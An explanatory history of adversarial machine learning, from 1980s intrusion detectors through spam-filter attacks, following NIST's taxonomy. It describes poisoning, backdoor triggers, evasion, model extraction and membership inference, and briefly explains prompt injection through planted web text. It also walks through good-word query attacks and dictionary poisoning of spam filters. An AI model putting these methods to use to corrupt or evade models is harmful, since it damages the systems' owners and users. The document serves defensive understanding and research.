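# How advances in machine learning created and answered threats to data and models, from the 1980s to 2026

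## Data, models and the ways they can be attacked

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a person. For example, a training program given many emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" produces a filter that can sort unlabelled emails. In computer security, defenders use learned models to watch networks for intruders and to detect malicious files. They also have to defend the models themselves, because somebody may want to steal or corrupt the examples, the finished model or the decisions that follow from it.

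The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, released a draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The profile separates securing AI systems from using AI for defence, and adds a third job, thwarting attackers who use AI. When NIST released the draft, Cuthill said that every organisation would ultimately have to deal with all three.

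Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, limit it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. They exclude ordinary hacking, such as breaking into the server that runs a model, even if the attacker steals the model. NIST issued their taxonomy to narrow the differences in terminology between the machine-learning and security communities. Researchers at Berkeley had drawn up an earlier one in 2006.

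### From collected data to a running service

Suppose a company wants its office doors to open when a camera recognises an employee. It collects photographs of its staff and labels each one with the person's name. These labelled photographs are the training data. The model is a long formula with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's first outputs are useless. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the output with the correct name, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the output is badly wrong and near zero when it is right. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next photograph.

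Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a model with weights $w$ on the photograph $x$, and $y$ for the right name. Training on $n$ photographs is then a search for weights that make

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

small, where $\ell$ is the loss on a single photograph. Nothing in that expression describes a face. Whatever skill the model ends up with comes from the photographs and their labels, which is why control over them is worth having.

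When the loss stops falling, the company tests the model on photographs it kept out of training, saves the weights as a file and loads the file onto a server. NIST calls everything up to the finished weights the training stage and everything after that the deployment stage. In deployment, a camera sends a new picture to the server, which returns a name and a confidence score. Running the model takes only the weights, so anyone who gets a copy of the file can run it without the photographs.

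An outsider can first attack while the company is still collecting training data. If some of the pictures come from the web, anybody who can post a picture can add to that data, but they may not control the picture's label. Attackers can face the same limit in malware detection, where they can submit files to a shared analysis platform but the labels come from antivirus signatures or other outside methods. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning without control over the labels "clean-label".

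An attacker can also target the training program. Most companies build on open-source libraries, and a person who can tamper with a library, or just with its random number generator, can change the resulting model without altering the training data. Many companies fine-tune existing models, which means they download weights that somebody else produced and continue the training on their own examples. They may inherit whatever the supplier put in those weights.

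Once the model is in service, anyone who stands in front of the camera chooses part of its input. If the company also sells its recogniser online, every customer has query access, meaning they can submit any picture and see the result. This access is more useful to an attacker when the service returns more detail, such as a confidence score to several decimal places along with the name.

Many services repeat these stages in a loop, because the owner keeps retraining the model on what users send. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and let it update in real time from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. Vassilev and colleagues describe two more real cases, one against Google's Gmail spam filter and one against VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. In all three cases the attackers acted after the release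 and relied on the next update. An ordinary user of such a service may therefore be able to influence its training data.

Large language models, which generate text, go through a longer version of the process that involves more parties. A developer pre-trains the model on text from across the internet, fine-tunes it to give useful and acceptable answers, and often sells access to other firms, which build applications on it. Some of these applications feed the model documents and web pages, so an outsider who can edit one of those pages can get text into the model without querying it. Because the model receives instructions and content through the same channel, text planted in a web page can act as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection.

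### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally classify violations by which of three aims they breach. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the information or made the system do something other than its job. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. For a learned model, each aim applies to the training data, the weights and the behaviour, and older methods of protection help least with behaviour.

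The company with the doors needs to keep its staff's photographs confidential for their sake, and the model's weights for its own, because the weights cost money to produce and would help anyone planning to fool the camera. Restricting access to both is a familiar task. But the model's answers depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the photographs, so the answers can leak information about either. Cryptographic methods can keep data secret throughout training, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may still reveal its data to someone who only asks it questions. (They call all of this "privacy" because the field does, though the word is slightly awkward for a firm's secret architecture.) The two kinds of secret also need separate remedies. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of a computation,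 protects the records but offers no guarantee for the weights.

Integrity checks have a similar gap. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether a dataset or weights file has changed since its publisher released it, but not whether the published version was clean. Hashes also can't guarantee a model's behaviour, because a model with untouched weights, trained on untouched data, can still misjudge an input that somebody has doctored.

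Keeping data and weights available is mostly a matter of keeping backups, but attackers can disrupt the availability of a model's behaviour in less familiar ways. They can poison a spam filter until it blocks so much ordinary mail that users switch it off, or send a model inputs that take far more computation and electricity than usual, which NIST calls an energy-latency attack. Indiscriminate poisoning tends to be noticeable because it lowers the model's accuracy on everything, but poisoning that changes the answer for one chosen person barely affects average accuracy, so the owner may never notice it.

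Prompting a chatbot to produce something its owner has forbidden fits badly under any of these aims, because the user hasn't necessarily stolen anything or stopped anyone else from using the chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a fourth goal for generative systems, misuse. The January 2024 edition of the taxonomy had called it abuse, and Vassilev explained in SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* that his team wanted a category that covered a wider range of exploits.

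*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a public draft from November 2026, sorts attacks along the same lines as the 2025 edition of the same title but replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. An executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the change is not evidence of how capable the systems are. The substantive change is in focus. NIST (2026) describes the draft as concerned with attacks on agentic systems, meaning models that take actions through other software, and gives those attacks an index of their own. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, and the 2025 edition is the latest final version.

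### The families of attack

Training turns data into weights, and the weights turn an input into an answer. Most of the attacks in this history interfere with one of those two steps or try to work out what went into it from what came out.

**Evasion** changes the input to a trained model so that the model misjudges it, and leaves the weights alone. When the target is a deep network, such an input is usually called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to see. But it can also be obvious. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US states used to check claims for unemployment benefit, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of somebody else. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past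 the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues count all of this as evasion, which is a broad use of the term, since some of it might have fooled a human clerk too.

**Poisoning** changes the training data, and therefore the model's weights. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's filter learned, so that later malicious messages would get through. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and poisoning is a common way to plant one. At the company with the doors, a backdoored model might work perfectly for months but admit any stranger wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker would have to get the sunglasses into the training photographs and later wear them at the door.

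**Model extraction** uses a model's answers to recover its weights or build a copy of it. A competitor might sign up for a paid service, send it many inputs, and use the answers to build a model that does nearly the same job. The copy can be useful even if its weights differ from the original's.

**Membership inference** is the attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a model was trained on patients in a study of a rare disease, finding out that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. The attack can work because training lowers the loss on the particular examples summed in $L(w)$, so a model often does better on them than on similar examples it was not trained on, and the difference can show in its confidence.

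**Model inversion** uses a model's outputs to reconstruct sensitive features of the people or classes it was trained on. Someone who knows an employee's name but not her face could start with a blank image and repeatedly adjust it to raise a face-recognition model's confidence in that name. The resulting image may resemble her, but it is a composite of what the model associates with the name, which Vassilev and colleagues distinguish from recovering a training photograph.

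Attackers can also combine these attacks. Extraction is often a first step, because an attacker with a good copy of a model can study it at leisure and prepare an evasion attack on the original.

### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or hard depending on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights, design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model and can usually only query it. Gray-box attacks cover the wide range in between, where the attacker may know the design but not the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

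An attacker who has the weights $w$ can compute, for every pixel of a photograph, whether making it lighter or darker would push the model towards the wrong name, and then change all the pixels at once accordingly. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate those directions by sending slightly different pictures and comparing the answers. This is slower, but hiding the weights gives only limited protection, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge of it, and try the result on the real target, where it often works too.

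A company that keeps its model's weights secret still has two reasons to test its defences against an attacker who has them. The first is that secrecy may not last, since weights can leak or be extracted, and attackers can build substitute models. The second, which I think is more important judging by the evidence in the taxonomy, is that a failed attack by someone who didn't know how the defence worked is weak evidence that the defence is secure. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, so confidence in a defence rests largely on failed attempts to break it. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. The field therefore calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence being tested.

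Few real attackers fit this standard. In a case study by Apruzzese and colleagues that the taxonomy reports, a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and 100 of them were adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything. To me, this suggests that withstanding tiny, precisely calculated changes to pixels does not show that a defence can withstand blurring. Defenders still need to assume a well-informed attacker, but they also need to consider a wide range of changes that attacker might make.

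These threats matter most for models that do security work, because such models both provide protection and need it. Attackers rarely target a program that sorts holiday photographs, but they write the files that a malware detector has to judge. Security detectors also need regular retraining because what counts as normal keeps changing. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that protect industrial control systems and are retrained on the plant's sensor readings. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that the real attack passes as normal operation.

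## Learning programs as intrusion detectors, 1985–1999

Detectors that keep relearning what counts as normal go back to the 1980s, when many people often shared a single large computer, logging in from terminals. Some of these machines kept an audit trail, a log of who had done what. Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) wrote in *IDES* that a security officer looking for intruders in the trail had to read through stacks of printout and could look for only a handful of obvious patterns.

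Lunt and her colleagues worked at SRI International, a research institute in California. They built on a model that Dorothy Denning set out in a 1985 SRI report with Peter Neumann and in a 1987 article, *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. A detector based on this model keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new audit records with it, reports anomalies and updates the profile. A separate set of rules is used to detect known kinds of misuse. SRI's version, the Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES), rested on the hypothesis that exploiting a computer's weaknesses requires using it abnormally, so unusual use should reveal an intruder.

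### How IDES learned a user's habits

The 1988 IDES prototype monitored one mainframe at SRI. Whenever a user logged in, ran a monitored command or opened a password-protected directory, the mainframe recorded the user, the action and its target, any error, the computing resources used and the time. It encrypted this audit record and sent it to IDES, which ran on separate workstations so that a flaw in the mainframe would not also expose the detector.

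IDES described each session, from login to logout, by 25 measures, including processor time, errors, commands used and hours of activity. Eleven more measures covered remote machines and the mainframe as a whole. For measures that were not already numbers, such as which terminal someone used, IDES scored each choice by its rarity, as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the share of past uses. In a worked example, a user called Tom had used terminal A three times out of six, which gives $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. When he first used terminal D, IDES assumed a probability of 0.001, which gives a score of about 6.9.

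A session was now a list of numbers $x$. Tom's profile held his average for each measure, $\mu$, and a covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each measure varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together. IDES computed

$$t^2 = (x-\mu)\,C^{-1}\,(x-\mu)^{T},$$

the session's distance from Tom's average, scaled by his own variability. Heavy processor use might be ordinary for him in a long session and strange in a short one, and this formula can pick up the difference. If $t^2$ fell outside the range that should contain 95% of his sessions, IDES raised an alarm and listed up to five measures that lay more than two standard deviations from his average.

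An intruder can do a lot of damage before logging out, so IDES repeated the test after every audit record. Most totals are low early in a session because little has happened yet. IDES therefore replaced any below-average value with the user's average until the session ended.

Once a day, IDES multiplied the weight of the old data by 0.9862 and added the day's sessions. Since $0.9862^{50} \approx 0.5$, data lost half their influence in 50 days. If Tom changed jobs and began using a compiler, his profile would gradually come to include it.

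### What learning added to hand-written rules

A typical rule for the SRI system treated more than three failed logins in a row on one account within five minutes as a break-in attempt. Such rules need no record of past behavior, so they work on a user's first day, but somebody has to think of them. Lunt and colleagues wrote that a defender who relies on rules alone is always trying to catch up with attackers, because the greatest threat may be an attack nobody has tried yet. A profile can flag an attack that no expert has described, as long as the attack makes the account look unusual. It can also treat running a compiler at midnight as suspicious for one user and routine for another.

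SRI kept the rules as well because profiles miss some kinds of misuse. When a user works erratic hours from several places, almost anything is normal for them, and somebody else using their account could easily go unnoticed. An employee who has always abused their privileges has a profile in which the abuse is normal. IDES partly addressed this by comparing users with a group, such as other clerks. The rule component was still unfinished in 1988, but the final project report, *A Real-Time Intrusion-Detection Expert System (IDES)* (Lunt, Tamaru and colleagues, 1992), described a working one. It had rules for Sun workstations, and SRI was developing others with the FBI, which used its own version of IDES to monitor an IBM mainframe. SRI's successor system, NIDES, also combined profiles and rules. In *Detecting Intruders in Computer Systems*, Lunt assigned the profiles to catching masqueraders,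 who use somebody else's account, and the rules to catching known types of intrusion.

False alarms were a serious problem. Even with perfect statistics, a 95% threshold would flag about one ordinary session in twenty. An earlier version's statistics were imperfect because they assumed that the measures, after suitable transformation, followed a bell curve. When the SRI team tested that version on data from their mainframe, the false alarm rate was "unacceptably high".

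They replaced the assumption with each user's actual record. The 1992 version sorted past values of a measure into 32 intervals and scored a new value by how rarely the user had produced one that unusual. In an example using processor time, 1% of a user's past values fell in the lowest interval and 35% in the most common one. A new value in the lowest interval would score about 2.6, because a variable that follows a bell curve falls more than about 2.6 standard deviations from its average 1% of the time. A value in the most common interval would score zero. IDES then added up the squares of the scores, which ignored for the time being how the measures varied together.

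The 1992 report suggested setting the highest alert level so that it might produce one false alert every 100 days. If that rate applied to each user separately, an organisation with 1,000 users would have ten false top-level alerts to investigate each day.

### Moving the profile

IDES added flagged sessions to the profile along with the rest. Many would be false alarms, and leaving them all out would have stopped the profile from following real changes in a person's work. If the administrator confirmed an intrusion, IDES could restore the previous day's profile, but it kept no older ones, so an administrator who took a week to decide could no longer undo the damage this way.

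The 1988 report also described an attack that might never raise an alarm. An insider who knew about the monitoring could change their behaviour slowly until the profile had shifted with it, and then "safely mount an attack" from within the new normal range. The insider could also widen that range by gradually making their behaviour more varied.

The update rule gives an idea of how long this would take. For someone who logs in once a day and has a long-established profile, each new session makes up about 1.4% of the average. If this person kept every session one standard deviation above their current average on some measure, a single session would rarely cause an alarm. But assuming the standard deviation stayed fixed, the average would rise by 0.014 standard deviations a day, or about five in a year, so behaviour that was highly abnormal in January would be average by December. The 1992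 report recommended a half-life of 30 days, which lets a profile adapt sooner to an honest change of job but should also let a patient insider shift it faster.

Lunt and colleagues said an insider could do this, but they reported no case of anyone having done it and no test of IDES against it. As a remedy, they proposed measuring how fast, and in which direction, each user's average and spread were changing. These trend tests were still in development in 1988, and they would have had difficulty distinguishing an attack from a new project or a promotion, which also produces a trend.

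### A neural network that recognised users by their commands

By the 1990s researchers were also trying neural networks, whose weights a training program adjusts example by example. Several early designs predicted a user's next command from the last few and treated an unexpected command as a warning. A 1992 system by Debar and colleagues, the most recent of these designs that Ryan, Lin and Miikkulainen discussed in *Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks* (1997), predicted the next command correctly about 80% of the time.

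Ryan and his co-authors thought the order of commands mattered less than which ones a person used and how often. One user prefers the editor vi and another emacs, and some people only read email. Their Neural Network Intrusion Detector (NNID) counted how often each user ran each of 100 common commands in a day. The network took these counts as input, each scaled to one of 11 levels. It had ten outputs, one for each user of a research group's computer at the University of Texas at Austin. If the strongest output was for someone other than the account's owner, or if no output reached 0.5, NNID signalled an anomaly.

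The researchers collected 12 days of logs, totalling 89 user-days. They trained the network on eight days and tested it on the other four, and repeated this with four random splits. On average it recognised the rightful user 93% of the time, a false alarm rate of 7%. Each test covered only 24 user-days, so this meant fewer than two false alarms per split. All of them involved one person, who rarely used the computer and had only three days of data.

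NNID's reported detection rate of 96% came from a test on 100 artificial user-days, with each command's count drawn at random from the values that real users had produced. The network classified 63% of them as belonging to none of the ten users and attributed the other 37% to one of the ten. Ryan and colleagues reasoned that an intruder on a stolen account would escape only if the network happened to name that account's owner, a one-in-ten chance, so about 3.7% would go undetected. They called the test suggestive, since they knew of no way to construct a representative sample of real intrusions. It shows that NNID could detect a random mixture of habits. An intruder who had studied the victim's habits, or who needed only two or three ordinary commands, would be much harder to detect.

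NNID also depended on clean training data. The researchers chose this computer partly because few outsiders knew of it, so the logs were probably free of intrusions. Training the network took about 90 seconds, and they expected to repeat it periodically as people's habits changed. They discussed such changes only as a source of false alarms. But if an intruder were already active during the logging, the network would learn the intruder's commands as part of the victim's profile.

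### The first theory of hostile training data

Theorists were meanwhile asking how much bad data any learning program could tolerate. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning, now called the probably approximately correct model. In this model, a learner receives random examples labelled by an unknown rule. With high probability, it must produce a rule that errs on less than a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, whatever distribution the examples come from.

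In 1985 Valiant added malicious errors to his model of learning. Each example is genuine with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ an adversary chooses it freely. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learning program's current state. Valiant suspected that learning would then be "only feasible with very low error rates". In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, Kearns and Li proved a limit that largely supports his suspicion.

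Their proof uses separate sources of positive and negative examples, but the idea is easier to see with one source. Suppose two candidate rules for labelling sessions agree on everything except night-time logins from remote machines, which make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of genuine sessions. Rule A labels these logins harmless and rule B labels them intrusions. If A is true, genuine examples of night-time logins marked "harmless" arrive at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$. The adversary uses its whole share, $\eta$, to supply night-time logins marked "intrusion". If B is true, it supplies the same logins marked "harmless". The learner sees exactly the same mixture in both situations when

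$$\eta = (1-\eta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

If the learner then picks one rule and the other is true, it will be wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, so it can't guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. An adversary with a larger share can get the same result by supplying honest examples part of the time.

For $\varepsilon = 0.10$ the limit is $0.10/1.10$, or about 9.1%. Of 1,100 training examples, on average 1,000 would be genuine, including 100 night-time logins with the correct label. The adversary's 100 examples would be night-time logins with the wrong label. The learner would receive 100 of each and have no way to tell which were genuine. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. A faster computer or a better algorithm wouldn't help either.

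The adversary's advantage comes from concentrating its errors. If 9.1% of all labels were wrong at random, about 91% of the night-time logins would still have the right label, and the learner could follow the majority. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had shown that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with random mislabelling at any rate below one half. Kearns and Li also showed that, for finite classes of rules, an exhaustive search succeeds against malicious errors at rates below $\varepsilon/4$, or 2.5% in this example, though the search may be impractically slow. The true limit is therefore roughly proportional to the permitted error, $\varepsilon$.

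Learners that see only one kind of example can be much more fragile. For rules that require a particular combination of $n$ yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that a learner given only positive examples can tolerate a corrupted fraction of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. With 100 features and an allowed error of $\varepsilon = 0.10$, that is about 0.1%. IDES also built its profiles without labelled examples of intrusions, but it used averages and covariances rather than rules of this type, so the figure can't be applied to it.

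There is little sign that the people building intrusion detectors used this theory. The eight works in the bibliography of the 1988 IDES report concern intrusion detection, audit trails and breaking into operating systems, and the reference list of Ryan and colleagues nine years later contains no learning theory either. Kearns and Li motivated their error model with an occasionally faulty teacher training an expert system, unreliable transmission equipment and hardware faults, rather than with intruders. They used an adversary in the model to avoid assuming that such faults would follow a predictable pattern.

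The mathematics also fitted the detectors poorly. It assumed labelled examples, a fixed rule to learn and an adversary who controlled only a limited share of the data. An IDES profile had no labels and was meant to adapt as the user's behaviour changed. An insider's profile was built entirely from the insider's own sessions, so the adversary supplied all the data. The spam filters of the next decade matched the theory more closely because they learned from labelled messages, some of which were written by spammers.

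## Spam filters and the first attacks on trained classifiers, 2002–2012

Early spam filters used handwritten rules, and somebody had to write another rule for every new trick. In August 2002 the programmer Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* popularised an alternative that researchers had been testing since 1998. A program counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, and builds the filter from those counts. When spammers change their vocabulary, the user marks the messages that got through and the program counts again. The filter can also adapt to its owner's mail, since "mortgage" is suspicious in a student's mail but routine in a bank clerk's. Within a few years Bogofilter, POPFile, SpamBayes and several other filters worked this way. SpamAssassin added a learned component to its other checks.

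### How a filter adds up words

The most popular method, naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message containing the words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it computes

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(w_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Each word therefore has a fixed weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. A filter that simply adds up weights like this is called linear.

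Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so that the first term is zero, and the threshold is 1.0. "Prize" has a weight of +2.5, which means it is about 12 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "free" has a weight of +1.5. A message with both words scores 4.0, and the filter blocks it. The spammer then leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds "meeting" (−1.5), "thesis" (−1.0) and "agenda" (−1.0). The score falls to 0.5, and the message passes.

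Because the filter adds up the evidence from each word and no word is conclusive, enough innocent words can outweigh any number of incriminating ones. Graham considered this weakness in December 2002 and thought spammers would fail to exploit it, because the most innocent words in someone's mail are the names of friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a stranger doesn't know.

### Finding the good words

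John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, tried two attacks on his own filter and presented them at a conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports the results. In the first attack, he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. For the second, he put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when somebody has opened it. He used this feedback to train a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam through. Graham was right that a stranger doesn't know the words, but an attacker can learn them from the filter's decisions. Graham-Cumming considered the attack impractical, and blocking remote images in the mail program removes that source of feedback.

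Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested such attacks on a larger scale. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

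Adding random dictionary words to a spam message made the filter more likely to catch it, because so many spammers had already tried this that an average dictionary word now counted as evidence of spam. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could compile a list of them from public sources without querying the filter.

An attacker who could query the filter could do better still. The attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it passes, then changes the passing message into the blocked one a word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by one word and lie on either side of the threshold. The attacker then adds each dictionary word in turn to the version that was only just blocked, and any word that makes it pass is a good word. A longer version of the search also compares the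 good words with each other to find the strongest.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two, missing 31% less spam. But it gave a few words very large negative weights, and an attacker who found those words needed only nine of them. Both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, more than most users would tolerate. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.

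The only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. The attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and more than 99%, but after Lowd and Meek retrained the two filters on disguised messages, both blocked about as much spam as they had originally. The experiment covered one scenario, and the remedy depends on a defender being able to retrain faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd and Meek assumed and said they hoped was true.

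In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek studied querying as a general problem. They asked how much an attacker must learn about a classifier to get an input past it while changing it as little as possible. For linear classifiers, they gave algorithms that need only a moderate number of queries if the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and has one example of each class. Researchers later used queries to copy commercial models.

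### Planning for the spammer's next move

Retraining reacts to an attack that has already happened. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate attacks by treating classification as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with gains and losses. The spammer loses something with every change to a message and gains something if the message gets through.

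In the example above, the spammer has to lower the score by at least 3.0. Suppose adding a word costs 1, deleting "prize" costs 4 because it weakens the pitch, and a delivered message is worth 5. Adding the three innocent words lowers the score by 3.5 at a cost of 3. Deleting "prize" and adding "agenda" lowers it by the same amount but costs 5, so the spammer does best by adding the three words. If a delivered message were worth only 2, every disguise that worked would cost more than that, and the spammer would leave the message alone. With thousands of words to choose from, finding the lowest-cost disguise is a hard combinatorial problem, but Dalvi and colleagues showed that rounding the weights makes it manageable.

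The filter can make the same calculation. For each message, it works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. A message containing all five words is now suspicious because it is the easiest disguise for "prize" and "free". Dalvi and colleagues found in spam experiments that such a filter could greatly outperform a standard one.

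This analysis assumes that each side knows the other's costs, that the spammer knows the filter's weights, and that the spammer believes the filter has not been adjusted to detect disguised spam. Lowd and Meek called these assumptions unrealistic. When no attack comes, the adjusted filter also misclassifies some messages that the original would have classified correctly, as Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) noted in *The security of machine learning*. Dalvi and colleagues mostly analysed a single move by each player because finding a stable outcome for the full game was computationally infeasible.

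Instead of just changing the words of a message, many spammers between about 2005 and 2007 put the sales pitch in an attached picture, sometimes with a paragraph of harmless text underneath. A filter that read only text had no suspicious words to score, even if it had been retrained recently. Developers responded with filters that analysed the pictures, but these could take significantly longer per message than text filters. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by sending so many images that the processing delayed ordinary mail.

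### The Berkeley taxonomy

By the mid-2000s there were attacks on spam filters, intrusion detectors and programs that wrote signatures for computer worms, but no common way to compare them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed classifying attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack looks for the trained model's mistakes without changing it. The second is the type of violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks on one chosen message to attacks on any message.

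The first two axes give four kinds of attack on a spam filter, and the examples here follow the group's 2010 article:

| | Causative | Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrity** | Send harmless messages that use the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Disguise a spam with synonyms or good words |
| **Availability** | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail | Forge the victim's address on a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies fill the inbox |

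For the first cell, Barreno and colleagues gave the example of a spammer who wants to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer could prepare the filter by first sending "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't distinguish the two messages, because they contain the same words.

In this report's terms, causative attacks are poisoning, and most exploratory integrity attacks are evasion. The axes don't cover stealing information, although the 2006 paper mentioned that knowing a classifier's decision boundary might reveal something confidential about its training data.

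Barreno and colleagues also calculated the cost of poisoning a simple anomaly detector. The detector accepts anything within a distance $R$ of the average of its training points, and adds whatever it accepts to the training set. An attacker who wants it to accept some distant point places each new point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. If the detector started with $N$ points, the attacker's $i$-th point moves the average by $R/(N+i)$. Moving it by $D$ times the radius takes $M$ points, where

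$$D \le \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N+i} < \ln\frac{N+M}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M > N\left(e^{D}-1\right).$$

With 1,000 initial points, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the average by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. The number grows exponentially with distance because the average never discounts old points. IDES, the intrusion detector of the 1980s, gradually discounted old data, so a patient insider could keep moving its profile at a steady rate.

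The 2006 paper proposed several defences, in a section that it described as speculative:

- **Regularisation** adds a penalty for complicated models to the training objective, for instance the sum of the squared weights. This limits how far a few poisoned examples can pull the model.
- **Randomisation** makes the position of the boundary slightly unpredictable, so that an attacker aiming at one message has to push further to be sure of success. It also causes more errors on ordinary data.
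- **Detection** can mean testing a retrained model on known intrusions, or watching for a cluster of inputs near the boundary, which may be someone probing it.
- **Information hiding** keeps the training data or the features secret. Barreno and colleagues assumed that attackers would know the algorithm anyway, and doubted how much secrecy would gain.

Lowd and Meek had already found some evidence on two of these, although for evasion rather than poisoning. When they penalised large weights more heavily in the maximum entropy filter, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. They were sceptical about random answers, because an attacker can repeat a query and average out the noise.

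### Poisoning SpamBayes

The Berkeley group next attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads that sorted mail into spam, legitimate mail (called ham) and "unsure". In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. They also assumed that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over the headers. The filter's owner always labels the attacker's messages as spam, which is correct, so checking the labels would not help.

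For each word, SpamBayes computes a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam),

$$\text{word score}=\frac{s}{s+h},$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of ham messages that contain it. The filter then pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value and combines the most telling scores in a message.

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam that contains a whole dictionary. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and "thesis" occurs in 20 ham messages and no spam. Its spam score is 0. After 101 dictionary emails are added to the training data as spam, 101 of the 5,101 spam messages contain the word and its score is about 0.83, so the filter now treats it as a sign of spam. The score of a word that occurs in 500 ham messages and five spam messages would rise only from about 0.01 to 0.17.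 The attack therefore does most damage to less common words, which often distinguish a person's real mail.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on messages from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages plus 101 attack emails, about 1% of the total. When the attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an internet discussion system, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email as spam or unsure. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings of real mail.

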